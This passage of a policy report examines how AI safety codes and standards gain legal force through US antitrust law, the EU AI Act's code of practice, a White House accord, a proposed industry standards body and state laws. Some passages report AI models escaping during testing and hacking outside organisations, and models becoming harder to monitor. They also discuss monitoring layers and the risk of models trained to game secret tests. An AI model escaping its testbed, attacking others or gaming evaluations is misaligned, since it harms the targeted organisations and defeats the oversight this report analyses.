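Official force also makes a standard more useful to a company that wants to exclude a rival. McDonnell & Miller dominated the American market for devices that shut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. In 1971 a much smaller company, Hydrolevel, won an important customer with a device that waited briefly before shutting off the fuel.

Nearly every state had adopted the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code as law. A vice president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. He and his colleagues worked with the subcommittee's chairman on a letter asking whether the code allowed a device with a delay. The chairman sent back an official reply suggesting that such a device would be unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage the customers of a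 competitor, Hydrolevel.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law for its volunteers' scheme, even though the society had gained nothing from it. The volunteers had acted with the society's apparent authority, and the Court thought liability would push standards bodies to supervise their volunteers.

In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), companies controlled a vote on a standard rather than an interpretation of one. Builders run electrical wires through protective pipes, which were traditionally steel. A manufacturer of plastic pipes proposed that the National Electrical Code allow them too, and an expert panel agreed. Steel companies then recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against plastic pipes at its 1980 annual meeting. The proposal lost by 394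 votes to 390.

American antitrust law protects joint lobbying, and the leading steel company argued that it had really been lobbying governments, many of which routinely turn the code into law. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the association was a private body whose members included people with a financial interest in the result. But the plastic-pipe maker sought damages only for sales it lost because buyers and inspectors chose to follow the code, not for losses caused by governments adopting it.

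A company whose product is excluded by a private standard may find it easier to recover damages while the standard is voluntary than after it becomes law. A mandate can do more harm, because customers can't choose the excluded product at all, but it also shifts part of the responsibility to the government. An endorsement leaves the private parties that wrote the standard more exposed to a lawsuit.

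### What government approval protects

Honest standard-setting is usually legal. American courts weigh its benefits, such as safer or compatible products, against any damage to competition. They look for an open process in which no group of competitors controls the result. A 2004 law lets a standards body limit its antitrust liability to actual damages, instead of the usual triple damages, if it meets criteria like OMB's for openness and balance. The companies taking part don't get this protection. EU guidelines treat a standard as normally harmless if anyone can take part in writing it, the process is transparent, access is on fair terms and nobody has to follow the result.

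Government approval alone adds little protection against antitrust liability. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had jointly bought surplus petrol to keep prices up, and held that tacit approval by federal officials would not have excused them. Companies that agree on a standard because an agency encouraged them to could face similar liability, particularly if they also agree to punish any company that refuses to adopt it.

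Compulsion matters under competition law because a firm that follows a standard to obey the law doesn't need an agreement with its competitors. The EU's Court of Justice has held that competition law doesn't penalise companies for conduct that national law forces on them, but still applies if national law only encourages it.

Close government supervision can also protect companies from antitrust liability. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that stockbrokers' jointly fixed commissions were exempt from antitrust law because Congress had given the Securities and Exchange Commission the power to supervise them, and the commission had used it. But in 2015 the Court found that North Carolina's dental board had no immunity when it ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. Practising dentists controlled the board, and no disinterested state official had reviewed its orders.

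A supervised agreement can be voluntary. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Defense Production Act to set up an agreement among suppliers of masks, medicines and other pandemic goods. Companies could choose whether to join, and those that followed the agreement had a defence against antitrust claims. Officials had to approve and monitor the joint work.

These distinctions matter for AI developers, whom some critics already accuse of forming a cartel. Agreeing on how to test a model for dangerous abilities is close to ordinary standard-setting. Sharing information about a newly discovered danger resembles sharing information about cybersecurity threats, which the FTC and the Justice Department said in 2014 was unlikely to break antitrust law if companies designed it properly. An agreement to delay new models is riskier because it restricts what customers can buy. In 1978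 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they could ban competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings, so developers can't assume a safety motive would protect them.

In December 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them, which made planning harder. Developers can still ask the Justice Department to state in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. The letter does not bind private parties, so a competitor that the plan excluded could still sue.

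## How does the European Union give force to AI codes and standards?

EU officials organise much of the work on common AI safety standards, whereas AI developers in the United States who want such a standard have to organise it themselves and accept some antitrust risk. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets out duties in general terms and gives the European Commission several ways to get the details written.

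The Act treats general-purpose AI models and high-risk AI systems separately. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many kinds of task, and other companies build them into their own products. High-risk systems do specific jobs in which a mistake could seriously harm someone, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. General-purpose models have had a code of practice since 2025. High-risk systems were supposed to have harmonised standards by then, but the standards were late and the EU postponed the duties that depended on them.

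### The options in the Act

Two of the options below involve an implementing act, a binding measure that the Commission adopts after a committee of member state officials votes on it.

| Option | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What a firm that declines must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice judged adequate (Article 56) | Independent experts, with developers and others taking part | No one by law, though signatories promise to follow it | Another adequate way of meeting its duties |
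| Code given "general validity" (Article 56) | The same experts, but the Commission approves the text by implementing act | Unclear | Either another adequate way, or no other way is open |
| Harmonised standard (Article 40) | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | No one by law | That its own method meets the Act, without the presumption of conformity |
| Common specifications (Article 41) | The Commission, by implementing act | No one by law | That its own method is at least equivalent |

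The Commission can write common specifications only if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. Similarly, the European Union's *Article 56 Codes of practice* (2024) allowed the Commission to write common rules for general-purpose models if no code was finished by 2 August 2025, or if its AI Office, which supervises these models, found the code inadequate. Developers therefore negotiated under the threat of imposed rules, as Australian trade associations did over online safety, but a European code judged adequate stays optional.

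A code also gives a company less protection than a harmonised standard, because following a code creates no presumption of conformity. A developer can cite its adherence to the code as evidence of compliance, but the Commission still judges each case. The Act treats the code as a stopgap until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists, and the Commission had not requested one when the code took effect.

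### Writing the code

The AI Office began recruiting participants in July 2024, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting that autumn. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the working groups and write the text. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and took comments on each. Developers also attended separate workshops. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

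Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* gives a participant's view. The non-profit, whose members include AI companies, contributed to all four working groups and found that the final text included most of its recommendations.

Developers could argue about the code's wording but had no vote on it, so the code is not strictly a privately negotiated standard. But they could refuse to sign, and a code that no leading developer had signed would have been of little use to the Commission. This probably gave developers more influence than other participants had.

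### What the safety chapter requires

The chapters on transparency and copyright are for developers of all general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter is for developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

A signatory must write a safety framework that sets out in advance how much risk it will accept. For each serious danger, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon, the signatory then collects general information, evaluates the model, works out how the harm could come about and estimates the risk. It must also keep monitoring the model after release, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) explains. The signatory must send the AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market.

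The evaluations can include simulations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must be reproducible and must inform the decision about whether the risk is acceptable, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. Independent outsiders normally have to evaluate the model too. A company is exempt if the model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier one, or if the company has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator.

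The code specifies a procedure but lets each company set its own pass mark, so two signatories could test their models for the same dangerous ability with equal care, get the same result and make opposite decisions about release. The code also does not name tests that every company must run, so results from different companies may be hard to compare.

Officials have been explaining the code's vaguer parts since it took effect. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers one commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The code requires companies to divide this work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report analyses the wording as a lawyer would a statute, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and produces a detailed checklist.

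Signatories also meet the AI Office in a taskforce to discuss how to apply the code. In July 2026 they discussed when a signatory may accept more risk because a competitor has already released a comparably risky model. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office said this was allowed only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. If the exception were easy to use, a single company that had not signed the code could weaken every signatory's commitments by releasing a risky model.

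Officials can make the code stricter in practice through how they interpret it, without anyone signing again, but a revised text applies only to companies that sign it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version. A signatory may withdraw at any time. The EU therefore avoids binding companies to future versions, but it could lose signatories if a new version is stricter.

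### Signatories and holdouts

Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral among the code's signatories. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the copyright rules in particular.

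The Act lets developers of less risky models skip the safety chapter, but it contains nothing about signing that chapter alone. The Commission still accepted xAI's signature on only that chapter. It holds that a company loses the code's benefits only for the chapters it leaves out.

| | OpenAI | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapters signed in 2025 | All three | Safety and security | None |
| Bound by the AI Act's duties? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
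| How it can show compliance on safety | By following the code | By following the code | By making its own case |
| How it can show compliance on transparency and copyright | By following the code | By making its own case | By making its own case |

In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised signatories greater predictability and less paperwork. It said it would mainly check whether they were following the code, and would not necessarily treat a signatory as having broken its commitments if it needed time to implement them all. Signatories can still be fined, but the Commission takes their commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount.

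A company that doesn't sign the code has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the law. The European Commission suggests a "gap analysis" comparing those measures with the code's. It also warns that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

Meta may therefore have to compare its own measures with those in a code it rejected. An aircraft-software company that departs from DO-178C is in a similar position, but Meta probably has fewer fixed requirements to match because the code leaves so much for each company to decide. Latham & Watkins expects the AI Office to look for measures comparable to the code's, but argues that holding a non-signatory to the code itself would undermine the code's voluntary nature.

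There is little evidence that signing the code has changed what companies do. In July 2026 OpenAI described how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*), but this is the company's own account and can't show what it would have done without signing. Meta and xAI both published safety frameworks (xAI's was a draft) in February 2025, before the final code existed, so having a framework was not unique to signatories. It would be useful to compare how thoroughly companies test similar models and how often they delay or restrict releases as a result.

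### Does the code have general validity?

The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, found the code adequate on 1 August 2025. Latham & Watkins writes that this endorsement gave the code "general validity". If that were right, the endorsement might matter a great deal to Meta.

The Act's 2024 text treats assessing a code and giving it general validity as separate steps. Article 56(6) requires the AI Office and the Board to assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result. It also allows the Commission to approve a code and give it general validity by an implementing act, which requires the committee procedure. The August 2025 finding was only an adequacy assessment, and Digital Policy Alert records it as recognising a voluntary tool. Latham & Watkins also describes the code as one option for showing compliance, so it may have used "general validity" loosely.

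The Commission does not appear to have adopted an implementing act for the code since then. In December 2026, the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, still described two ways to comply. His *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters another way. That wording also suggests that the code serves as a benchmark for companies that have not signed it.

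The Commission took the same approach to a second code, on labelling AI-generated content. It gave a favourable opinion on 8 July 2026 and the Board found the code adequate the next day, according to the Portuguese law firm Morais Leitão. This code is also voluntary, but the labelling duties behind it are mandatory.

The Act doesn't define general validity, so its effect is uncertain. On a strict reading, the code would become the only way to comply, even for companies that had not signed. Meta would have to follow all three chapters, and xAI the two it refused. In this report's terms, the Commission would have turned an endorsement into a mandate. The argument for this reading is that general validity must add something to an adequacy finding, and the Act mentions no other effect.

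The Act's wording suggests otherwise. It says that developers who don't adhere to an "approved" code must show that they comply by other adequate means. Article 56(6) also uses "approve" for the implementing act, so developers apparently keep this choice after the Commission adopts one. The Act's preamble likewise says that developers may choose not to rely on codes. This seems the better reading, and under it Meta could still try to show compliance by other means. But it would find it harder to argue that the code goes beyond the Act once the member states' committee had voted on the text.

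### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model, order changes and restrict a model's availability in the EU.

It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026; Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. The chance of being caught may deter companies less than the size of the fine, since the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, *EU AI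 Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler gives 24 August. 24 August is more likely, because Mätzler's firm deals with the AI Office on behalf of developers and 29 August was a Saturday.

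One set of requests went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models, and asked about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor their models after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Arab 48 reports that the Commission also wrote to Chinese companies. Receiving a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law, but companies can be fined for ignoring one or giving a misleading answer.

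Mondaq does not mention refusal to sign the code as a reason for the second set of requests. But most recipients may not have signed, because signatories had probably already talked to the AI Office. The Commission hasn't published the recipients' names, so outsiders can't check whether it has kept its promise to ask signatories for less.

Public scrutiny has fallen mainly on two full signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was looking into both companies after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked the companies in November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming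 harder to monitor.

Signing doesn't stop the Commission from questioning a company after a serious incident. But the Commission had a specific reason to question these two, so this isn't evidence that it treats signatories and non-signatories alike. xAI isn't a clean comparison either, because the Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, when it opened an investigation of X in January 2026 over sexual images made with xAI's Grok.

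The incidents have also raised doubts about whether the AI Act's duties, which underlie the code, cover models that escape while a company is still testing them, Euronews reported. Much of the Act applies when a company puts a product on the market, which may not have happened yet for a model under test. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab 48. If she is wrong, signatories might still have promised to take precautions during testing, but there would be no legal duty for the Commission to enforce if they broke that promise.

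By late November the publicly reported steps were all requests for information. Several campaign groups, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and others urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. Uuk reports that they also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. The FAA had the same problem with light-sport aircraft, where it relied on manufacturers' own declarations.

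### Late standards for high-risk systems

For high-risk AI systems, the EU chose its usual method of product regulation. The AI Act sets essential requirements, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and harmonised standards provide the detail. In May 2023, before lawmakers had agreed on the Act's final text, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and in October 2025 they shortened their procedures, including by skipping a final vote on some drafts, hoping to finish the main standards by the end of 2026.

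The independent experts wrote the code for general-purpose AI in less than a year. CEN and CENELEC had a harder job in some ways, because their standards had to cover many kinds of product and win the support of national standards bodies. A harmonised standard also gives a company that follows it a presumption of conformity, so mistakes in it have greater legal consequences.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them in a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. For systems used in fields such as employment, education and migration, the duties now start on 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.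 The duties did not change, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), compliance had been more burdensome than lawmakers expected, partly because the standards were late and partly because member states were slow to set up the authorities and the system for assessing products.

The two delays make each other worse. A company that makes software for sorting job applications can assess its own product with or without a standard, but without one it has to decide for itself how accurate the software must be. A company that makes facial-recognition systems can assess its own product only if it follows harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, like the speaker maker with its own security design. Without standards, specifications or notified bodies, the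 company has no legal way to sell its product.

A voluntary standard can therefore delay a binding law. The delay also benefited companies that had waited. A business that spent money in 2025 working out the requirements itself gained little legal advantage over a competitor that did nothing and got another 16 months to comply.

This may give companies a reason to delay a standard, since their employees sit on many of the committees that write them. The newness of the subject and the short deadline could explain the delay here without anyone having stalled. The Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus would have strengthened the incentive by starting the duties a set time after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The final law fixed those two dates, so finishing a standard early does not bring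 the duties forward.

The Commission could also have used Article 41 to write common specifications once the standards were late. Private bodies would then not have controlled the timetable, but Commission officials would have had to solve the same technical problems as the standards committees, and if they had rushed, the result might have been worse than waiting for the standards.

The Omnibus adds to the standards bodies' work by requiring the Commission to request further documents, including standards where appropriate, for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and another product law. These documents are supposed to build on the AI Act's harmonised standards, so they can't be finished until those standards are. If the harmonised standards are still missing in December 2027, the EU will have to write specifications itself, enforce the duties without standards or specifications,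 or postpone the duties again.

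## What force do developers' safety standards have in the United States?

No US federal law requires AI developers to follow a safety standard. The president has approved a short set of promises by six large companies, and three of those companies are planning a private body to write standards for the industry. Several states have passed AI safety laws, but these mostly let each developer choose its own standard.

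### The White House accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence, and that day he ordered federal agencies to use it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

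The accord describes four layers of control for any company that trains and deploys frontier models. Staff monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, especially on hacking and on biological and chemical threats. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all three and makes sure problems get fixed.

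A model under test might get onto the internet and break into another organisation's computers, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did in 2026. Monitoring should catch the model before it gets that far. If it doesn't, the internal team should find out why the monitoring raised no alert, the auditor should test whether the fix works, and both should report to the board committee.

The accord leaves the details to each company. It does not appoint an auditor for the whole industry or set a single testing method, as Business Standard notes in *US AI accord*. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so no one had yet written a common standard for controls when the president endorsed the promise to have them.

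The companies that signed the AI accord with Trump face no penalty for breaking it. They accepted that it "may make sense" to turn its four layers into law one day, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). But the accord doesn't let any company inspect another, whereas American nuclear utilities had a shared institute inspect them after the Three Mile Island accident.

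### Who checks the deadlines

CNA (2026) reported that officials met the companies on 3 December and announced dates for some of these steps. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance with the accord.

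That committee is the only reviewer in the announcement. The company hires the auditor and writes the minimum standards itself. The White House did not name an official to decide whether an auditor is independent enough or a standard is strict enough, and it announced no consequence for missing a date.

One company could set a minimum standard of logging every connection a model makes during testing and stopping the test if the model reaches an outside address. Another could promise to review unusual activity once a month. Both would meet the January deadline. The committee's review is due on the same day as the standards, so a committee that meets early may have little to compare the company's conduct with.

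Outside auditors had no detectable effect on the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, perhaps because a company lost so little by doing badly.

AI developers may have more to fear, because the government has already acted against one of them by other means. In June the Commerce Department cited national security and imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to cut off access to its latest models. It lifted the restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). A company that breaks a commitment to the same administration might expect similar treatment.

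But an unwritten threat is a poor substitute for a standard, because companies can't tell what they must do to keep the threat from being carried out. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or an ordinary rule.

The government may still ask for more. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026). Its report is therefore due by about the beginning of February 2027, just after the companies' January deadline.

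### From a federal body to a private one

The companies that want common standards initially asked for more government involvement than the accord provides. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a frontier AI standards body under federal oversight. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that American brokers must join.

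In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a body that would set benchmarks and count any model scoring above certain thresholds as a frontier model. Developers would voluntarily share these models with the body up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, the standard would become mandatory, and no one could release a frontier model in the United States unless it had passed.

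Developers would help design the first tests, but Hassabis wants the body to build enough expertise to write its own and keep them secret. Otherwise a developer could train a model to do well on the tests without making it any safer.

Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the White House was considering an independent regulator with industry input. Officials drafted an executive order, but Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed new regulation and the order stalled. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything further, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026).

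OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As of early December, it does not appear to have launched.

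李 lists its intended tasks. The Standards Authority would:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- work out how developers should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made;
- certify independent auditors.

Certifying auditors could matter soon, because each signatory of the White House accord has to hire an auditor by the end of December and no common qualification for the job exists yet. If the Standards Authority later certifies auditors, customers and officials could more easily tell a serious audit from a superficial one. But the companies that pay the auditors would then also run the body that certifies them.

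As of September, the working group had not decided whether the Standards Authority should test models itself or leave that to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small Commerce Department office that already does some testing. It also had not decided who could be a member. The organisers did not expect Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download, to be in the first round of assessments, though their models could be included later if they reached the threshold.

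### What brokers face and developers would not

Suppose a brokerage recommends risky bonds to retired customers and hides the risk. That breaks a FINRA rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved. FINRA can demand the firm's records and then fine or expel it. Expulsion usually ends the firm's business with the public, because federal law requires firms to join FINRA before they can deal with the public. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

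A developer that releases a frontier model without completing the Standards Authority's tests has broken no rule if it never joined. If it did join, the membership contract might allow a fine or expulsion, but an expelled developer could keep selling the same model. Expulsion would hurt it only if customers, insurers or investors cared about membership.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported in September |
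|---|---|---|---|
| Must firms take part? | Yes, nearly all brokers who deal with the public | Not at first; later, to release a frontier model in the US | Not settled, and no law requires it |
| Who approves the rules? | The SEC | Not specified, but under federal oversight | No government agency |
| What can happen to a firm that breaks them? | A fine or expulsion from the trade | Eventually, no US release | Not set out |

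*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies say they are following FINRA's model, but that their plan doesn't define any enforcement powers. So far, the companies have copied FINRA's private ownership and industry funding, but not the law that requires brokers to obey it.

Ramzanali and Lenhart also point out that FINRA enforces federal securities laws as well as its own rules, so Congress has already decided much of what brokers must do. An AI body would have no comparable federal safety law to enforce.

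The SEC has explicit statutory power to delegate to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. Congress has given the energy regulator a similar role over NERC, the electricity grid's standards body, so Fortune (2026) overstated the case in calling the SEC the only federal agency with such power. Both arrangements required an act of Congress. An executive order might have given the AI companies a federal partner, but it could not have forced every developer to join.

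### Speed, expertise and independence

The companies argue for a private body on grounds of speed and expertise. Models improve so quickly that a test can become too easy within months, and Hassabis suggests updating the tests every quarter at first. Government rule-makers rarely work that fast, and the workplace-safety regulator took decades to replace some outdated standards. The body would also need a lot of computing power and highly paid specialists, so Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the money.

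The point about expertise has support outside the companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written by former government AI officials and a digital-policy specialist, acknowledges that the people able to test frontier models well are now concentrated in private companies. Some members of the working group told The Information that the Commerce Department's testing office might lack the resources for the job.

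These are good reasons to let specialists write the tests but weaker reasons to leave the tests voluntary, and Hassabis didn't use them to argue for voluntary tests. Congress could require developers to pass tests that a private body updates every quarter, and let an agency reject bad revisions. Private bodies already revise mandatory American standards for infant products under a similar arrangement.

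The strongest doubt is that a body funded by developers may hesitate to fail their models. The Council on Foreign Relations paper compares this arrangement with that of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. It recommends that only money from outside the industry pay for writing the definitions of "safe" and "tested", while developers could fund shared testing equipment.

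They also worry about outside evaluators' access to models. Evaluators currently see a model only if its developer agrees, usually under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. An evaluator who expects to need permission again next year has a reason to avoid offending the developer. A law could guarantee access, whereas a private body would have to negotiate it with its own members.

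Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, thinks self-regulation should have a small role in AI. His *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026) draws on financial regulation to argue that private bodies can't replace public oversight. The campaign group Better Markets is more critical. Ramzanali and Lenhart quote its view that there is "little evidence" FINRA can police brokers adequately, even with SEC oversight. If that is right, copying FINRA in full would not be enough, and copying it without the SEC would be worse.

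### The charge of a cartel

Some opponents say the plan would be too powerful. Critics including the Canadian developer Cohere have called it a cartel, a group of competitors that agree to limit competition among themselves. The three organisers would help decide which models count as frontier models, what tests those models face and who may carry out the audits. A $5 million test would hardly affect Google but might stop a small company from releasing a model.

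李 reports related fears in the industry that the Standards Authority could become a barrier to entry and that developers of open models would struggle to influence its standards.

Hassabis's proposal exempts models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, and reserves places on the board for independent experts and representatives of open-source AI. Any organisation could join the top group by building a capable enough model. These safeguards would work best if someone outside the industry enforced them. The Standards Authority might adopt similar ones, but without federal oversight its founders could change them.

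Leaving Meta and the developers of open models out of the first round spares them the immediate cost of the tests. But if they have no say while the founders write the first standards, they may later have to meet standards that suit the founders.

The charge is more serious for some of the planned work. Agreeing on a form for reporting incidents hardly restricts competition. But Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough, and that would carry far more antitrust risk. Federal supervision might have reduced that risk, so the companies lost some legal protection as well as some credibility when they lost the federal role.

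### What state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does the most to give a developer's own standards legal force. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and how they take account of national and international standards and the industry's accepted best practices.

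The law requires the company to follow its own framework but doesn't name a standard that the company must follow. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if the company departs from its framework, fails to report a serious incident, or makes a materially false statement about whether it is complying.

Suppose a company's framework commits it to having outside experts try to misuse every new model for hacking before release. If the company skips that step, it can be fined even if nobody is hurt. A competitor that promises only to "consider" outside testing can legally skip it. The law therefore penalizes a company for breaking its commitments, but not for making weak ones. A company can also lower its standards if it publishes the changed framework and its reasons within 30 days.

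This lets private standards gain legal force without federal action. If the Standards Authority publishes a testing standard and a developer writes it into its Californian framework, that developer could break the law by violating the standard. Developers that don't adopt the standard would remain free to ignore it.

However, the penalty is small. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company the main duties cover, while the EU can fine an AI developer 3% of its worldwide turnover. Companies may worry more about damage to their reputation than about the fine.

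New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

Illinois's law, SB 315, adds annual independent compliance audits beginning in 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. Without a common technical standard, auditors will probably spend much of their time checking a company's conduct against its own documents.

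California has passed two further laws about those who assess AI systems, both described in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that can assess models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. These standards apply to auditors and don't specify how safe a model has to be.

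An early version of SB 813 would have gone further by giving developers a safe harbour, meaning some protection in injury lawsuits, if an approved organisation had certified their model. Published summaries of the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed describe only the verification system.

Texas gives companies a legal incentive to follow a standard. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of deliberate misuses, such as building an AI system to encourage people to harm themselves. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows the risk-management framework for generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The company can instead follow another nationally or internationally recognised framework, which could include a private one.

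The reward for following a framework is modest, because a company that discovers the violation through testing or a customer complaint can use the defence without following one. The law also covers quite different dangers from the frontier-safety laws, so it gives a developer little extra reason to test whether a model could help build a weapon.

| Law | Requires a named safety standard? | What it does instead |
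|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | Makes large developers publish a framework and follow it |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Requires published frameworks and faster incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Apparently not | Adds yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Apparently not | Sets up a system of independent verification organisations |
| California AB 1405 | Only for auditors | Registers auditors and sets rules for their conduct |
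| Texas AI law | No | Gives a limited defence to companies that follow a recognised framework |

California may soon require more. On 18 November, Newsom released an expert group's recommendations that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards for all AI companies. Developers would have to undergo independent testing during training and deployment. The state could cap the use of AI to design successor systems and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Random Lengths News reports these as proposals, so they are not yet binding. If California passed them, it would have a mandate, and it would have to decide whether to write the standards itself or adopt a private body's standards.

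### When a broken promise becomes deception

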